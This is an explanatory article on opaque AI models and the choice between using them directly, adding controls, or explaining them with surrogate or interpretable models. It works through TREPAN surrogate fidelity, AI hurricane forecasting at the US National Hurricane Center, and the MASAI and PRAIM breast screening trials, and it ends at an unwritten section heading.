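# Opaque AI models: when to use them as they are, add controls, or explain them with a simpler model

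## What makes a model opaque, and the ways of dealing with it

An opaque model is a predictive model that people cannot follow from input to output, because the calculation is too complex or the owner keeps it secret. Many writers call such a model a black box. Lenders, hospitals, courts and weather services use opaque models, some of which predict very well. Whoever adopts one has to decide how much of its working they need to understand. They may rely on its test results alone, put checks around it, study it through a simpler model that imitates it, or reject it and train a model that people can read.

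### Complexity and secrecy

A predictive model is a rule that turns a description of a case into a guess about something not yet known. Most are now learned from examples. In the usual set-up, which Craven (1996) describes in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, a learning program receives pairs (x, y), where x lists the features of a case and y is the thing to predict. The program then builds a function f whose output f(x) should be close to y for new cases.

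Suppose a lender ranks loan applications with a model f. Here x holds an applicant's income, debts, missed payments and years in the current job, y records whether a past borrower repaid, and f(x) is a score between 0 and 1 that estimates the chance of repayment. The lender approves the applications ranked above some cut-off. A clerk can check f by hand if it is a six-line scorecard. If f is a neural network (layers of simple units, each of which adds up weighted signals from the layer before and passes on a result), the clerk could in principle still do all the sums, but would not learn from them why an applicant received a particular score.

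Craven gives several reasons why neural networks are opaque. Even the networks of 1996 had hundreds or thousands of numerical parameters. The effect of one feature also depends on the others, so two missed payments might lead to rejection for an applicant on a low income but hardly matter for one on a high income. Units in the middle of the network build their own features, which may not match any concept the lender uses. A concept the lender does use, such as financial distress, may be spread across many units, each of which also helps represent other concepts.

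Secrecy is a separate source of opacity. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, counts a proprietary function as a black box even if it is simple. The standard example is COMPAS, a risk score that US courts use. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), any trained reviewer could assess it if trade secret protection did not prevent them. Owners usually defend secrecy by arguing that competitors would copy the model or that applicants would "game" it. The legal scholars Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, think both defences justify much less secrecy than owners claim. Gaming, for instance, requires a score loose enough to exploit and a feature that applicants can change, and find worth changing, without becoming better borrowers. Someone who pays off a debt after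 learning that debts count is not gaming the score, because doing so makes them a better borrower.

A lender can end secrecy by publishing its model, but publishing a large network's parameters doesn't make the network less complex. Secrecy and complexity still overlap, because the lender chose to use a complex network. Cofone and Strandburg argue that claims of unavoidable complexity deserve some suspicion for that reason. They add that a lender can disclose useful information, such as the training data and the objective, even about a model that nobody can follow.

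### Four options for the lender

**Direct use** means relying on the opaque model because it performed well in testing. The lender sets aside some past loans during training, checks the model's scores against whether those borrowers repaid, and uses the model if it ranks them well. This takes little work and keeps all of the model's predictive accuracy. However, the lender knows the outcomes only of loans it granted, so it learns little from the test about the kinds of applicant it used to reject.

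An **added control** is anything outside the model that limits the effect of its errors. For example, a loan officer could review every refusal close to the cut-off. Software could also reject the score whenever an application looks unlike the training data and pass the case to a fallback, a simpler, trusted system such as the lender's old scorecard. Nobody has to understand the network to use these controls, but they depend on spotting the cases where it is likely to be wrong, and a badly mistaken score can look just like a good one.

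To build a **surrogate**, the lender runs many applications through the network, records the scores, and fits a simple model, such as a small decision tree, to them. The network still makes the decisions, while people study the tree.

The lender could instead train an **interpretable model** by fitting the small tree directly to the repayment records and using it to make the decisions. According to Rudin, such a model usually has a constrained form, such as using few features or having a score that can only fall as missed payments rise. The surrogate and the interpretable model might both be trees with ten questions, but the interpretable tree is the actual decision procedure, while the surrogate is a description of another model and can be wrong.

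Scholars disagree about how much accuracy the lender gives up by choosing the readable model. Rudin holds that there is often no significant difference for structured data with meaningful features, which describes a loan file well. Cofone and Strandburg say more cautiously that the loss varies and may often be small.

### Four questions people confuse

Someone who asks whether the loan model can be trusted may want to know whether it is accurate, whether it behaves safely, how it computes its output, or whether a rejected applicant can contest the result. Each question requires different evidence, and none of the options can answer all four.

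| | Accurate? | Safe? | How does it compute? | Contestable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct use | Yes, for inputs like those in the test | Only as far as the tests went | No answer | No answer |
| Added control | Catches some errors | Its main purpose | No answer | Only if a person can reopen the case |
| Surrogate | No answer | May turn up a suspicious pattern | An approximate answer, which needs checking | Offers possible reasons, which may be wrong |
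| Interpretable model | Needs testing like any other | Faults are easier to find, but nothing limits them | Yes | Yes, if the lender discloses it and hears appeals |

A model can be accurate but unsafe because accuracy is an average. Two loan models may each be right 90% of the time, but one may have scattered errors while the other makes most of its errors on creditworthy people from one town. Cofone and Strandburg propose that regulators look at how wrong approvals and wrong refusals are distributed across groups, which a lender can report without revealing anything about how the model works. Safety also covers rare cases that no test included, where a control can help even though high average accuracy can't.

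The last two columns of the table are also distinct. A refused applicant needs to know what data the lender held about them and which facts counted against them, and needs someone with the power to change the outcome. The network's weights are of little use to them, and a perfectly readable scorecard would help no more if the lender kept it secret. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), which analysed submissions on the subject, reports that opacity is a key challenge in designing for appeals and that human decision-making is often opaque too.

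### Fidelity and the inputs behind it

Whether a surrogate is any good depends first on how closely its outputs match those of the model it imitates. The name for this is fidelity. If f is the opaque model and g the surrogate, their average disagreement is

D(g, f) = E[(g(x) − f(x))²]

where E stands for the average over a stated set of inputs x. A small D means high fidelity. Suppose the network scores four applicants 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and the tree scores them 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2. The squared differences are 0.01, 0, 0.01 and 0, so D is 0.005. When both models only answer yes or no, coded as 1 and 0, each squared difference is 1 for a disagreement and 0 otherwise, and D is simply the share of cases on which they disagree. Much of the literature reports the complement, 1 − D, as a percentage of matching answers.

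D is defined only for a specified set of inputs. Suppose there are 1,000 applications, 950 from salaried people and 50 from the self-employed, and the tree disagrees with the network on 10 of the salaried applications and 25 of the self-employed ones. The disagreement rate is 3.5% over the whole set, which sounds excellent, but 50% among the self-employed. A self-employed applicant who receives an explanation drawn from the tree therefore has only an even chance that the tree and the network reached the same decision. *NN2Rules* (2022), which presents a method for turning a network into a list of rules, considers fidelity separately on the cases the network gets wrong, because people often consult explanations to find out what went wrong.

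The right set also depends on the kind of surrogate. A global surrogate is meant to imitate the opaque model everywhere, so its set should be the full range of applications. A local surrogate is meant to imitate the model only near a single input. For an applicant who scored 0.48 against a cut-off of 0.50, the set might consist of slightly altered copies of their application. A local surrogate can imitate the model very well on those copies and still be useless for the next applicant.

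Distribution shift is a change between the inputs used to fit or test a model and those it receives later. For example, the lender may have trained its network on years of low interest rates before rates rose, or it may start lending to students. Such a shift can reduce both the network's accuracy and the surrogate's fidelity, but for different reasons. Fidelity can fall because the surrogate matched the network on the old applications, and nothing guarantees that it will match on new ones. If a tree's highest income threshold is 80,000, its income questions give the same answers for 90,000 and 400,000, even if the network treats those incomes differently. Fidelity measured on last year's applications may therefore not hold for this year's.

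### TREPAN and the first surrogates

Researchers were extracting readable rules from neural networks by the late 1980s. One early method, which Craven credits to Saito and Nakano (1988), searched through candidate rules of the form "if A and B and not C, then yes" and tested each one against the network. Any yes/no feature can appear in such a rule, appear negated, or be absent, so n features allow 3ⁿ rules. With 20 features that is about 3.5 billion. Saito and Nakano limited the length of the rules, at the price of sometimes accepting a rule that the network did not obey. Other methods took the network apart and wrote rules for each unit, which worked only if the units behaved roughly like on/off switches. *A Survey of Neural Trees* (2022) gives the current names: "pedagogical" for methods that treat the network as a black box, "decompositional" for those that take it apart, and "eclectic"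 for mixtures. (Craven called the first two global and local, which is not what those words mean now.)

Craven and Shavlik introduced the TREPAN algorithm in the mid-1990s in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. Instead of searching through rules, as earlier methods did, TREPAN treats extraction as a learning problem in which the network's outputs serve as the correct answers. On the loan network, it would work as follows.

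1. TREPAN replaces the true outcome of each past application with the network's own verdict.
2. It grows a decision tree, always extending the branch with the most fidelity to gain, which it measures as reach × (1 − fidelity). A branch that 30% of applications reach, and where the tree already matches the network 90% of the time, scores 0.03. One that 10% reach, with a 60% match, scores 0.04 and goes first.
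3. To pick the next question for that branch it needs examples, and ordinary tree learners run short of them deep in a tree. TREPAN makes up new applications that fit all the answers leading to the branch and has the network classify them. In the experiments it considered at least 1,000 cases per question.
4. It stops extending a branch once the network's verdicts there are almost all the same, and stops altogether at a size limit, which Craven and Shavlik set at 15 questions.

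A question in the tree may test whether at least m of n conditions hold, for instance at least two of these three: no missed payments, income above 40,000, and five years in the job. The invented applications are a weakness because TREPAN draws the value of each feature separately. Some will combine values that no real applicant has, so part of the tree is fitted to the network's output on cases that will never arise.

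Craven and Shavlik tried the method on four tasks, alongside C4.5, a standard program that learns trees directly from the data. All figures are percentages on test examples.

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5 | 71.0 | 81.8 | 94.1 |
| DNA promoters | 90.6 | 84.4 | 87.6 | 85.7 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1 | 90.3 | 91.4 | 92.4 |
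| Congressional votes | 92.2 | 89.2 | 90.8 | 95.9 |

The networks were more accurate than C4.5 on every task, by 13.5 points on heart disease. The TREPAN tree, which is also a readable model, recovered most of that gap with 81.8% accuracy. C4.5 had failed to find a tree that accurate in the data set of 303 examples, so a good part of the accuracy apparently lost to readability was lost to a weaker learning method. Craven and Shavlik counted the questions and symbols in the trees but did not test whether people could read them.

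The table also shows why fidelity, which is how often the tree agrees with the network, differs from accuracy, which is how often the tree is correct. On the promoter task the tree was correct 87.6% of the time but agreed with the network only 85.7% of the time. There are two possible answers, so whenever the models disagree, exactly one is right. Going by the table's figures, that was the network in about 8.7% of all cases and the tree in about 5.7%. The tree's correct answers in those 5.7% of cases raise its accuracy, but they are errors in its description of the network, since a surrogate with perfect fidelity would copy all the network's mistakes.

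### The same output by another route

*Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization* (2019) states that the higher a tree's fidelity, the more reliable the conclusions people draw from it about the network. This is correct for conclusions about the network's outputs on the tested inputs, but it does not follow for conclusions about how the network produces those outputs.

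Suppose the loan network uses income and missed payments and ignores the applicant's postcode. Postcode correlates with both, so a surrogate tree could use it and still match the network on nearly every real application. A reader of the tree would then wrongly accuse the lender of judging applicants by postcode. The tree lacks mechanistic faithfulness, which means reaching the same outputs by the same internal steps. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note more generally in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that two models with identical behaviour can carry out radically different computations, and that one of them may rely on a shortcut that fails under distribution shift.

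More agreement on ordinary inputs cannot show whether the tree works the way the network does. Changing only the postcode on an application would reveal the difference in this case, because the tree's score would change and the network's would not. This test works even on a secret model, provided the owner answers queries. Testing whether two models that use the same features also combine them in the same way requires researchers to alter a part inside the network, make the matching change in the surrogate, and check whether the outputs shift together. This takes access to the model's internals, which outsiders often lack, and it is much rarer in the literature. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) reviews 362 publications that propose ways of measuring explanations. For surrogate models, it lists 34 references under "output faithfulness" and three under "internal faithfulness".

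Most later surrogates also work from the model's outputs. Researchers extended TREPAN with different kinds of tree and ways of generating examples. In 2016, Marco Ribeiro and colleagues published LIME, which fits a simple model around one prediction at a time. LIME made these local surrogates popular.

Surrogates for the internal activity of language models are newer. Barez and colleagues recount that by mid-2024 researchers were applying sparse autoencoders to models with billions of parameters. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that reconstructs the first one's internal activity from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope that people can name each feature. In 2024 and 2025, researchers also built surrogates that imitate what a component of the model does with its input, and combined them into replacement models whose steps people can trace.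 All these surrogates imitate activity between input and output, so a close match is evidence about how the model reaches its answer as well as what the answer is. That evidence is not conclusive, and Barez and colleagues warn that many of the features that sparse autoencoders extract may play no causal part in what the model does.

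## Hurricane forecasts from a model that gives no reasons

Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center, which issues the official predictions for tropical cyclones in the Atlantic and eastern Pacific, now rely partly on a model from Google DeepMind. It predicts a storm's path and wind strength without giving reasons. Google released the model to researchers in August 2026, according to Google's *Our WeatherNext 2 AI model demonstrated a massive leap forward* (2026), so the model is opaque because it is complex, not because it is secret. The Center adopted it because it forecast well, which makes this a qualified case of direct use.

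### Solving equations and learning from past weather

A physical model divides the atmosphere into a grid of cells and starts from an estimate of the current wind, temperature and pressure in each. It uses the equations of fluid motion and heat to calculate how these will change over a short time step, then repeats the calculation until it reaches the date of the forecast. Predicting the winds that steer a cyclone requires a model of the whole globe, but a global grid is too coarse to show the storm's core, where the strongest winds are. Regional models with finer grids have therefore been better than global models at predicting intensity (the maximum sustained wind speed) and worse at predicting track (the path).

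A learned model does without the equations. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, write its calculation as

x(t + Δt) = M(x(t), θ)

where x(t) is the state of the atmosphere at time t, Δt is six hours, M is a neural network and θ stands for its parameters. Training adjusts θ until the network turns each past state into something close to the state that followed. To forecast five days ahead, the computer runs the network 20 times, each time on its own last output.

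*Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) describes DeepMind's version, WeatherNext Cyclones. It works from the last two states instead of one and covers 84 weather variables on a grid of cells about 28 km wide. Weather data on such a grid understate a cyclone's peak winds, and earlier learned models had the same error. DeepMind therefore also trained the network on a database of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones, so that it outputs each storm's position and wind speed directly. Random changes to the network at each step produce 50 different forecasts, or as many as 1,000, and their spread indicates how uncertain the forecast is.

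The model still depends on physics for its data. The past weather states it was trained on and the current state it starts from both come from physical models that weather centres correct with observations.

### From trial to routine use

The Center's director, Michael Brennan, planned to spend the 2025 season evaluating AI models against the traditional ones, according to FOX Weather's *Bryan Norcross discusses how AI will become critical forecasting tool*. The National Weather Service calls what followed a season of experimentation, in which staff and outside partners tested the AI tools before anyone used them for operational decisions. Forecasters then began to consult them alongside their other tools. Dan Brown, the Center's operations chief, says in eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) that AI models entered operations in late June 2025 and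 that the Center added DeepMind's model to some of its consensus aids in 2026.

A consensus aid averages the forecasts of several models, sometimes with weights, and usually beats its individual members. A new member helps most if it is accurate and tends to be wrong on different occasions from the others. Alet and colleagues found that their model's errors correlated with the physical models' errors about as much as those correlated with each other, and often less. Adding their model to the Center's track consensus, with a suitable weight, cut the error by 28% on average. The gain for intensity was 6%.

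### Two seasons of scores

Every six hours, the Center forecasts each active storm up to five days ahead. Afterwards its staff reconstruct the storm's path and strength from the observations and measure each forecast's error. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) gives the average errors for 2025. Track errors below are in nautical miles (1.85 km each) and intensity errors are in knots (nautical miles per hour). The European model is a global physical model, and HAFS is an American physical model for hurricanes. In each row below, all four forecasts cover the same cases.

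| 2025 season | Official | DeepMind | European | HAFS | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic track, 1 day | 31.1 | 26.4 | 37.8 | 45.1 | 170 |
| Atlantic track, 3 days | 81.4 | 66.5 | 102.7 | 107.1 | 103 |
| Atlantic track, 5 days | 168.5 | 173.1 | 174.5 | 180.2 | 59 |
| E. Pacific track, 1 day | 27.3 | 27.5 | 35.1 | 32.7 | 157 |
| E. Pacific track, 3 days | 52.6 | 45.3 | 71.0 | 85.4 | 87 |
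| E. Pacific track, 5 days | 111.9 | 87.3 | 136.1 | 163.1 | 49 |
| Atlantic intensity, 1 day | 9.3 | 9.4 | 14.8 | 10.7 | 174 |
| Atlantic intensity, 3 days | 14.6 | 14.6 | 29.6 | 16.2 | 104 |
| Atlantic intensity, 5 days | 20.4 | 21.9 | 35.3 | 21.8 | 59 |
| E. Pacific intensity, 1 day | 7.9 | 8.6 | 12.6 | 10.6 | 157 |
| E. Pacific intensity, 3 days | 10.5 | 12.9 | 20.3 | 13.8 | 87 |
| E. Pacific intensity, 5 days | 14.2 | 16.7 | 26.0 | 12.0 | 49 |

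DeepMind's model predicted storm tracks more accurately than both physical models in every row of the table. Its three-day track forecasts also beat the official ones in both oceans, by 18% in the Atlantic, but its five-day forecasts did not beat them in the Atlantic. Its intensity forecasts were roughly as accurate as the official ones in the Atlantic and worse in the eastern Pacific, where HAFS had the smallest error at five days.

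Some seasons' storms are easier to predict than others, so the Center also calculates skill:

skill = 100 × (e_b − e_f) / e_b

Here e_f is the forecast's error and e_b is the error of a simple baseline that uses only the storm's current motion and how past storms moved. For the three-day Atlantic tracks in the table, the baseline's error was 293.5 nautical miles, so DeepMind's model has a skill of 77% and the official forecast has a skill of 72%.

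DeepMind's model extended its lead in track forecasting in 2026. In Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), the meteorologist Michael Lowry gives results through 6 September for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. The model's track errors were smaller than the official forecast's, by as much as 30% at five days. They were also smaller than those of every other model in the comparison, which excluded the European model. Its intensity forecasts were only about as accurate as the official ones, and a consensus aid, which combines several models and corrects their biases, did best. Meszaros (2026) recounts in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* that in October the model placed Hurricane Isaias's landfall in the western Florida Panhandle from the start, while conventional models first pointed towards Louisiana. This is only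 one storm, so it is much weaker evidence than the averages.

Much of this evidence comes from people who co-wrote DeepMind's paper, including Cangialosi, Martinez and James Franklin, the former Center official who supplied Lowry's figures. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) provides an outside check from the French research institute INRIA and the insurer AXA. The researchers tested FGN, a DeepMind model that uses the same method, on storms from all oceans. For about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that they could compare, FGN gave the storm's actual positions a higher probability than the European physical model did.

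### Why the record counts for so much here

Few fields suit the direct use of an opaque model as well as hurricane forecasting does. Within five days, it is clear whether a forecast was right. The forecast doesn't change the storm's path, so the Center can score every forecast, whereas a lender can't learn whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Several rival models also forecast the same storms, so forecasters can check the model against them and use them if it fails.

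The 103 three-day Atlantic forecasts in the table cover only about 11 storms, and forecasts for the same storm six hours apart tend to go wrong together, so there are far fewer than 103 independent cases. Results from other years also favor the model. For storms around the world in 2023 and 2024, Alet and colleagues report an average five-day track error of 230 km, compared with 370 km for the European physical model's ensemble.

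A human specialist still issues the official forecast, which also provides some control over the model's use, much as radiologists make the final decision when hospitals try out AI in breast screening. Brown told AFP that individual models can "wildly flip" their projections from one run to the next. Specialists decide which models best fit the storm and use live aircraft and satellite data to judge its structure.

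This human step can make a forecast more or less accurate, depending on the measure. In the eastern Pacific in 2025, the official five-day track error was 112 nautical miles, compared with 87 for DeepMind's model, so forecasters would have done better by copying the model. But their intensity forecasts for Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica that October, were more accurate than every model's at nearly every range, as Brennan says in WeatherNation's *Atlantic Hurricane Season Closes Near Normal*.

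Forecasters also give up some accuracy to keep their forecasts consistent. DeepMind's model had the lowest track errors for Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to Hawaii in September 2026, but its predicted track jumped around between runs. The official forecast moved steadily eastward, and in Franklin's view it settled on the right track sooner. Local 10 points out that a steady forecast is more useful to officials planning an evacuation than one that changes every six hours.

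### Trust without understanding

Nobody at the Center can say how the network arrives at a track. Philosophers have asked whether it can still be reasonable to believe the output. *Grounds for Trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) takes up this question for computer simulations, which run through too many steps for anyone to follow. The same is true of the physical weather models, since a meteorologist knows which equations they solve but cannot retrace the billions of calculations behind a particular forecast.

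Durán and Formanek's answer, computational reliabilism, adapts an older theory of knowledge called process reliabilism. On that theory, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer can't explain the process. So a person may believe a simulation's result if the simulation is reliable. Durán and Formanek accept four kinds of evidence for reliability: checks of the program against its mathematics and against measurements, tests of whether the results survive changes in the assumptions, a history of successes and failures, and the judgement of experts. Durán later extended the view to algorithms in general. The evidence for DeepMind's model is strong on measurements and history but weaker on mathematics, because the model has no equations of motion to check it against.

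The philosopher Alex John London made a similar case for medicine in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and lithium steadies patients' moods for reasons that are still unclear. Trials justified the use of both drugs, while plausible theories of how the body works have led doctors to adopt treatments that turned out to be useless or harmful. London concludes that patients could suffer if hospitals preferred an explainable system to a more accurate one, but he adds the condition that hospitals should use a system only for the specific task it was tested on.

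The main objection starts from that condition. A model with a good record may still fail after a distribution shift, and averages can hide rare failures. The philosopher Paul Humphreys has argued that an error can be statistically insignificant and still serious enough to make people withdraw their trust. Pangu-Weather, an earlier learned model, had this sort of weakness. According to *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025), it predicted cyclone tracks better than physical models overall between 2020 and 2024 but did worse on the rare storms that turned suddenly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

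### Storms missing from the training data

Sun and colleagues tested the objection with FourCastNet, a learned weather model that takes fairly little computing power to train. They trained it from scratch on different selections of weather data from 1979 to 2015. One selection included all the data, and another left out every moment when the air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. That threshold roughly corresponds to cyclones of Category 3 or above on the five-step scale of hurricane strength, and applying it removed a quarter of the data. Because a model might do worse simply from having less data, they also made a control selection of the same size by deleting other moments at random and keeping all the strong storms.

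They trained five copies on each selection and tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. Each copy forecast every storm from two starting times, one early in the storm's growth and one later, using 51 slightly different starting states each time. This produced 5,100 forecasts per selection at each starting time.

The copies trained on complete data and the control copies forecast the storms' deepening fairly well but somewhat underestimated it. The copies trained without strong storms failed to forecast Category 5 strength. Their pressures barely fell below 980 hectopascals, whereas a Category 5 storm in this data set is below 970. When the forecast began with a storm already stronger than any tropical one in their training data, they predicted that it would weaken. A coastal town relying on these forecasts would have prepared for a moderate hurricane instead of a devastating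 one, and nothing in the output indicated that the forecast was unreliable.

Nobody could have spotted the problem from the usual scores either. The copies trained without strong storms did as well as the others on global weather, on Category 1 and 2 storms, and even on the tracks of Category 5 storms. Tracks depend mostly on large-scale winds, which are not rare. DeepMind's strong record on tracks is therefore poor evidence of how well it would forecast the intensity of a storm of unprecedented strength.

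The model seems to need training examples of the same kind and strength as the storm it forecasts, but they can come from another part of the world. Sun and colleagues also trained copies of the model without strong storms from one ocean, either the North Atlantic or the western Pacific. These copies predicted Category 5 storms in that ocean much better than copies trained without strong storms anywhere, though usually not as well as those trained on complete data. Deep storms outside the tropics, which remained in every version of the training data, did not help, probably because different physical processes drive them.

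FourCastNet is an older model, and Sun and colleagues expect, but have not shown, that the result carries over to newer ones. Alet and colleagues argue that their model overturns the view that machine learning does badly on extremes. They point to rapid intensification, when a storm's winds rise by at least 30 knots in a day. A standard score for predicting it (hits divided by the sum of hits, misses and false alarms) rose from just under 0.3 with earlier models to 0.5. But their training data contained strong storms, so this is evidence about events that are rare in the record, while Sun and colleagues asked about events absent from it. Even for kinds of storm in the record, Chalumeau and colleagues found that FGN still tended to underestimate peak winds. However, they measured these winds on the weather grid and did not test the separate wind-speed output that DeepMind trained on observed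 cyclones.

One finding suggests that a partial understanding of the model might not have helped. In a real cyclone, above the lowest layer of air, the inward push from the pressure difference roughly balances the outward forces of the rotating wind. Sun and colleagues checked the forecasts for this balance and found that it failed within about 200 km of the centre, both in copies of the model trained on complete data and in copies trained without strong storms. An inspector checking the physics would have faulted both kinds and could not have told which would miss a Category 5 storm, but a list of the storms in the training data would have shown this.

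## Breast cancer screening with a radiologist as the check

The Hurricane Center finds out within days whether a forecast was right, but a tumour missed in breast cancer screening can go undetected for two years, and by then it may be harder to treat. A screening programme that adopts an opaque model therefore has good reason to have a radiologist check the model's output before it affects a patient's care. A Swedish trial of 105,934 women compared one version of this added control with screening by radiologists alone.

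### How the Swedish trial divided the work

Screening programmes take mammograms (breast X-rays) of women who mostly have no symptoms. The European standard is double reading, in which two radiologists examine every woman's images. If they find something suspicious, the programme recalls her for further tests. Breast radiologists are scarce in many countries, so a safe way to skip some second readings would be valuable.

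The trial, called MASAI, ran at four sites in southwest Sweden from April 2021 to December 2022. It used Transpara, a commercial system whose source code is secret. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) describe the procedure in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected*.

1. Once a woman's images were ready, a computer assigned them at random to AI-supported reading or to ordinary double reading.
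2. In the AI group, Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. The scale was meant to put about a tenth of examinations at each score.
3. Examinations that scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist, and those that scored 10 went to two. Transpara also flagged roughly the riskiest 1%, and the radiologists had instructions to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.
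4. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, Transpara also marked suspicious areas on the images, but the marks stayed hidden until the radiologist switched them on at the end of the reading.
5. The radiologist cleared the woman, recalled her, or referred a difficult case to a meeting where two radiologists decided together.

The trial also had a fallback. When the software failed, as it did for 342 women, their images went through ordinary double reading.

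### What the trial established

The table combines the results from Hernström and colleagues with the final results from Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Interval cancers are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

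| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

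AI support cut the number of readings by 44% and increased cancer detection by 29%, with almost no additional false alarms. Finding more cancers does not always help patients, because some tumours would never have caused harm. Of the 76 additional cancers, 53 were invasive, mostly small tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes. The other 23 were in situ, meaning they had not grown into the surrounding tissue. AI support did not increase detection of the lowest-grade in situ cancers, which are the most likely to be harmless.

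Interval cancers were the trial's main outcome because they show what screening missed. The ratio of the two rates is 0.88, hence the widely reported 12% reduction. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* presents the reduction as an established effect. *AI support in breast cancer screening*, an announcement from Lund University, which led the trial, also gives the figure, along with the counts of 82 and 93.

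The trial was designed only to test non-inferiority, meaning that AI-supported reading is not worse than double reading by more than a limit set in advance. A programme might want AI-supported reading even if it were only about as good, because it takes much less of radiologists' time. The limit was 20%, so the ratio had to be below 1.20. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true ratios that fit the data, ran from 0.65 to 1.18. All of it is below 1.20, so the new method narrowly passed.

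The same interval includes 1, which would mean no difference. The data fit anything from a 35% reduction in interval cancers to an 18% increase. If AI support had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large in about 41% of such trials. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, therefore calls the reduction nonsignificant. The same caution applies to the 27% drop in aggressive types of interval cancer, from 59 to 43, which Gommers and colleagues report only as a description of the data.

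The difference in sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, is statistically significant. Sensitivity in the AI group is 338 / (338 + 82), or 80.5%. Most of the improvement comes from the additional cancers found at screening, and the rest from the 11 fewer interval cancers. Finding harmless tumours would also raise sensitivity, so the increase is weaker evidence of benefit than a clear fall in interval cancers would have been. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the programme does not recall for further tests.

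### A result about an arrangement

MASAI compared two ways of organising screening, so its good results reflect the combined work of Transpara and the radiologists. Transpara alone would have performed quite differently. Radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the 655 women it flagged as highest risk. Recalling all of them automatically would have added about 400 women to the 1,110 the programme did recall.

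The radiologists' judgement wasn't independent of the model either. Hernström and colleagues deliberately showed them the scores, hoping that low scores would reduce false alarms and high scores would reduce missed tumours. The trial cannot separate the effect of the scores from that of the marks or of the second reader for high-risk cases. Two earlier studies, in Sweden and Hungary, found only 4–5% more cancers after adding AI to a single reading. Hernström and colleagues suggest that different software, or a different way of using it, could explain MASAI's larger gain.

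Updating the software also changes which mammograms go to a single reader. MASAI used version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared that version with version 2.1 on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but both versions gave it to about 45% of interval cancers. Under MASAI's rules, more than half of the interval cancers, which the Norwegian radiologists had missed, would therefore have gone to a single reader.

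Moving a model to new hospitals can also cause problems. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a test of Google's mammography model at 12 sites in the British health service, in which the model did not affect patients' care. The researchers found a distribution shift and had to reset the model's thresholds.

Many Swedish regions have already begun using AI-supported screening, according to Lund University. Jessie Gommers told The ASCO Post that the results do not support replacing radiologists, because at least one must still read every examination under this method (*Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*).

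### The German safety net

The German study PRAIM gave the model a different role. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women at 12 sites. Two radiologists still read every examination, and either could choose to use viewing software from the company Vara, whose staff co-wrote the study.

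- It tagged the examinations that its model found clearly unsuspicious as "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. This covered 57% of all examinations.
- For the 1.5% that the model found most suspicious, it set up a "safety net". The radiologist read the images without help. If they called the examination unsuspicious, an alert appeared and showed the suspicious area, and they could change their decision or reject the alert.

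After statistical adjustment, the detection rate was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 5.7 per 1,000 screened without it, an increase of 17.6% (confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rate was slightly lower with AI, at 37.4 per 1,000 compared with 38.3.

The adjustment matters because nobody assigned women to groups at random. Some radiologists read the examinations tagged "normal" in Vara's software and then switched to their usual program for the rest, partly because Vara's software at first could not zoom in on all four images at once. The group without AI therefore contained more of the cases likely to be cancer. Eisemann and colleagues had to change their planned analysis to give the most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to be in either group, given the pair of readers and the model's tag. The unadjusted rates were closer together, at 6.4 and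 6.0 per 1,000.

PRAIM is therefore weaker evidence than MASAI that AI caused the improvement. But it covered 119 radiologists and five makes of X-ray machine, compared with 16 radiologists and one make in MASAI, so its result is less likely to depend on local conditions. PRAIM had not yet followed the women long enough to count interval cancers.

### A sepsis alert that hospitals installed first

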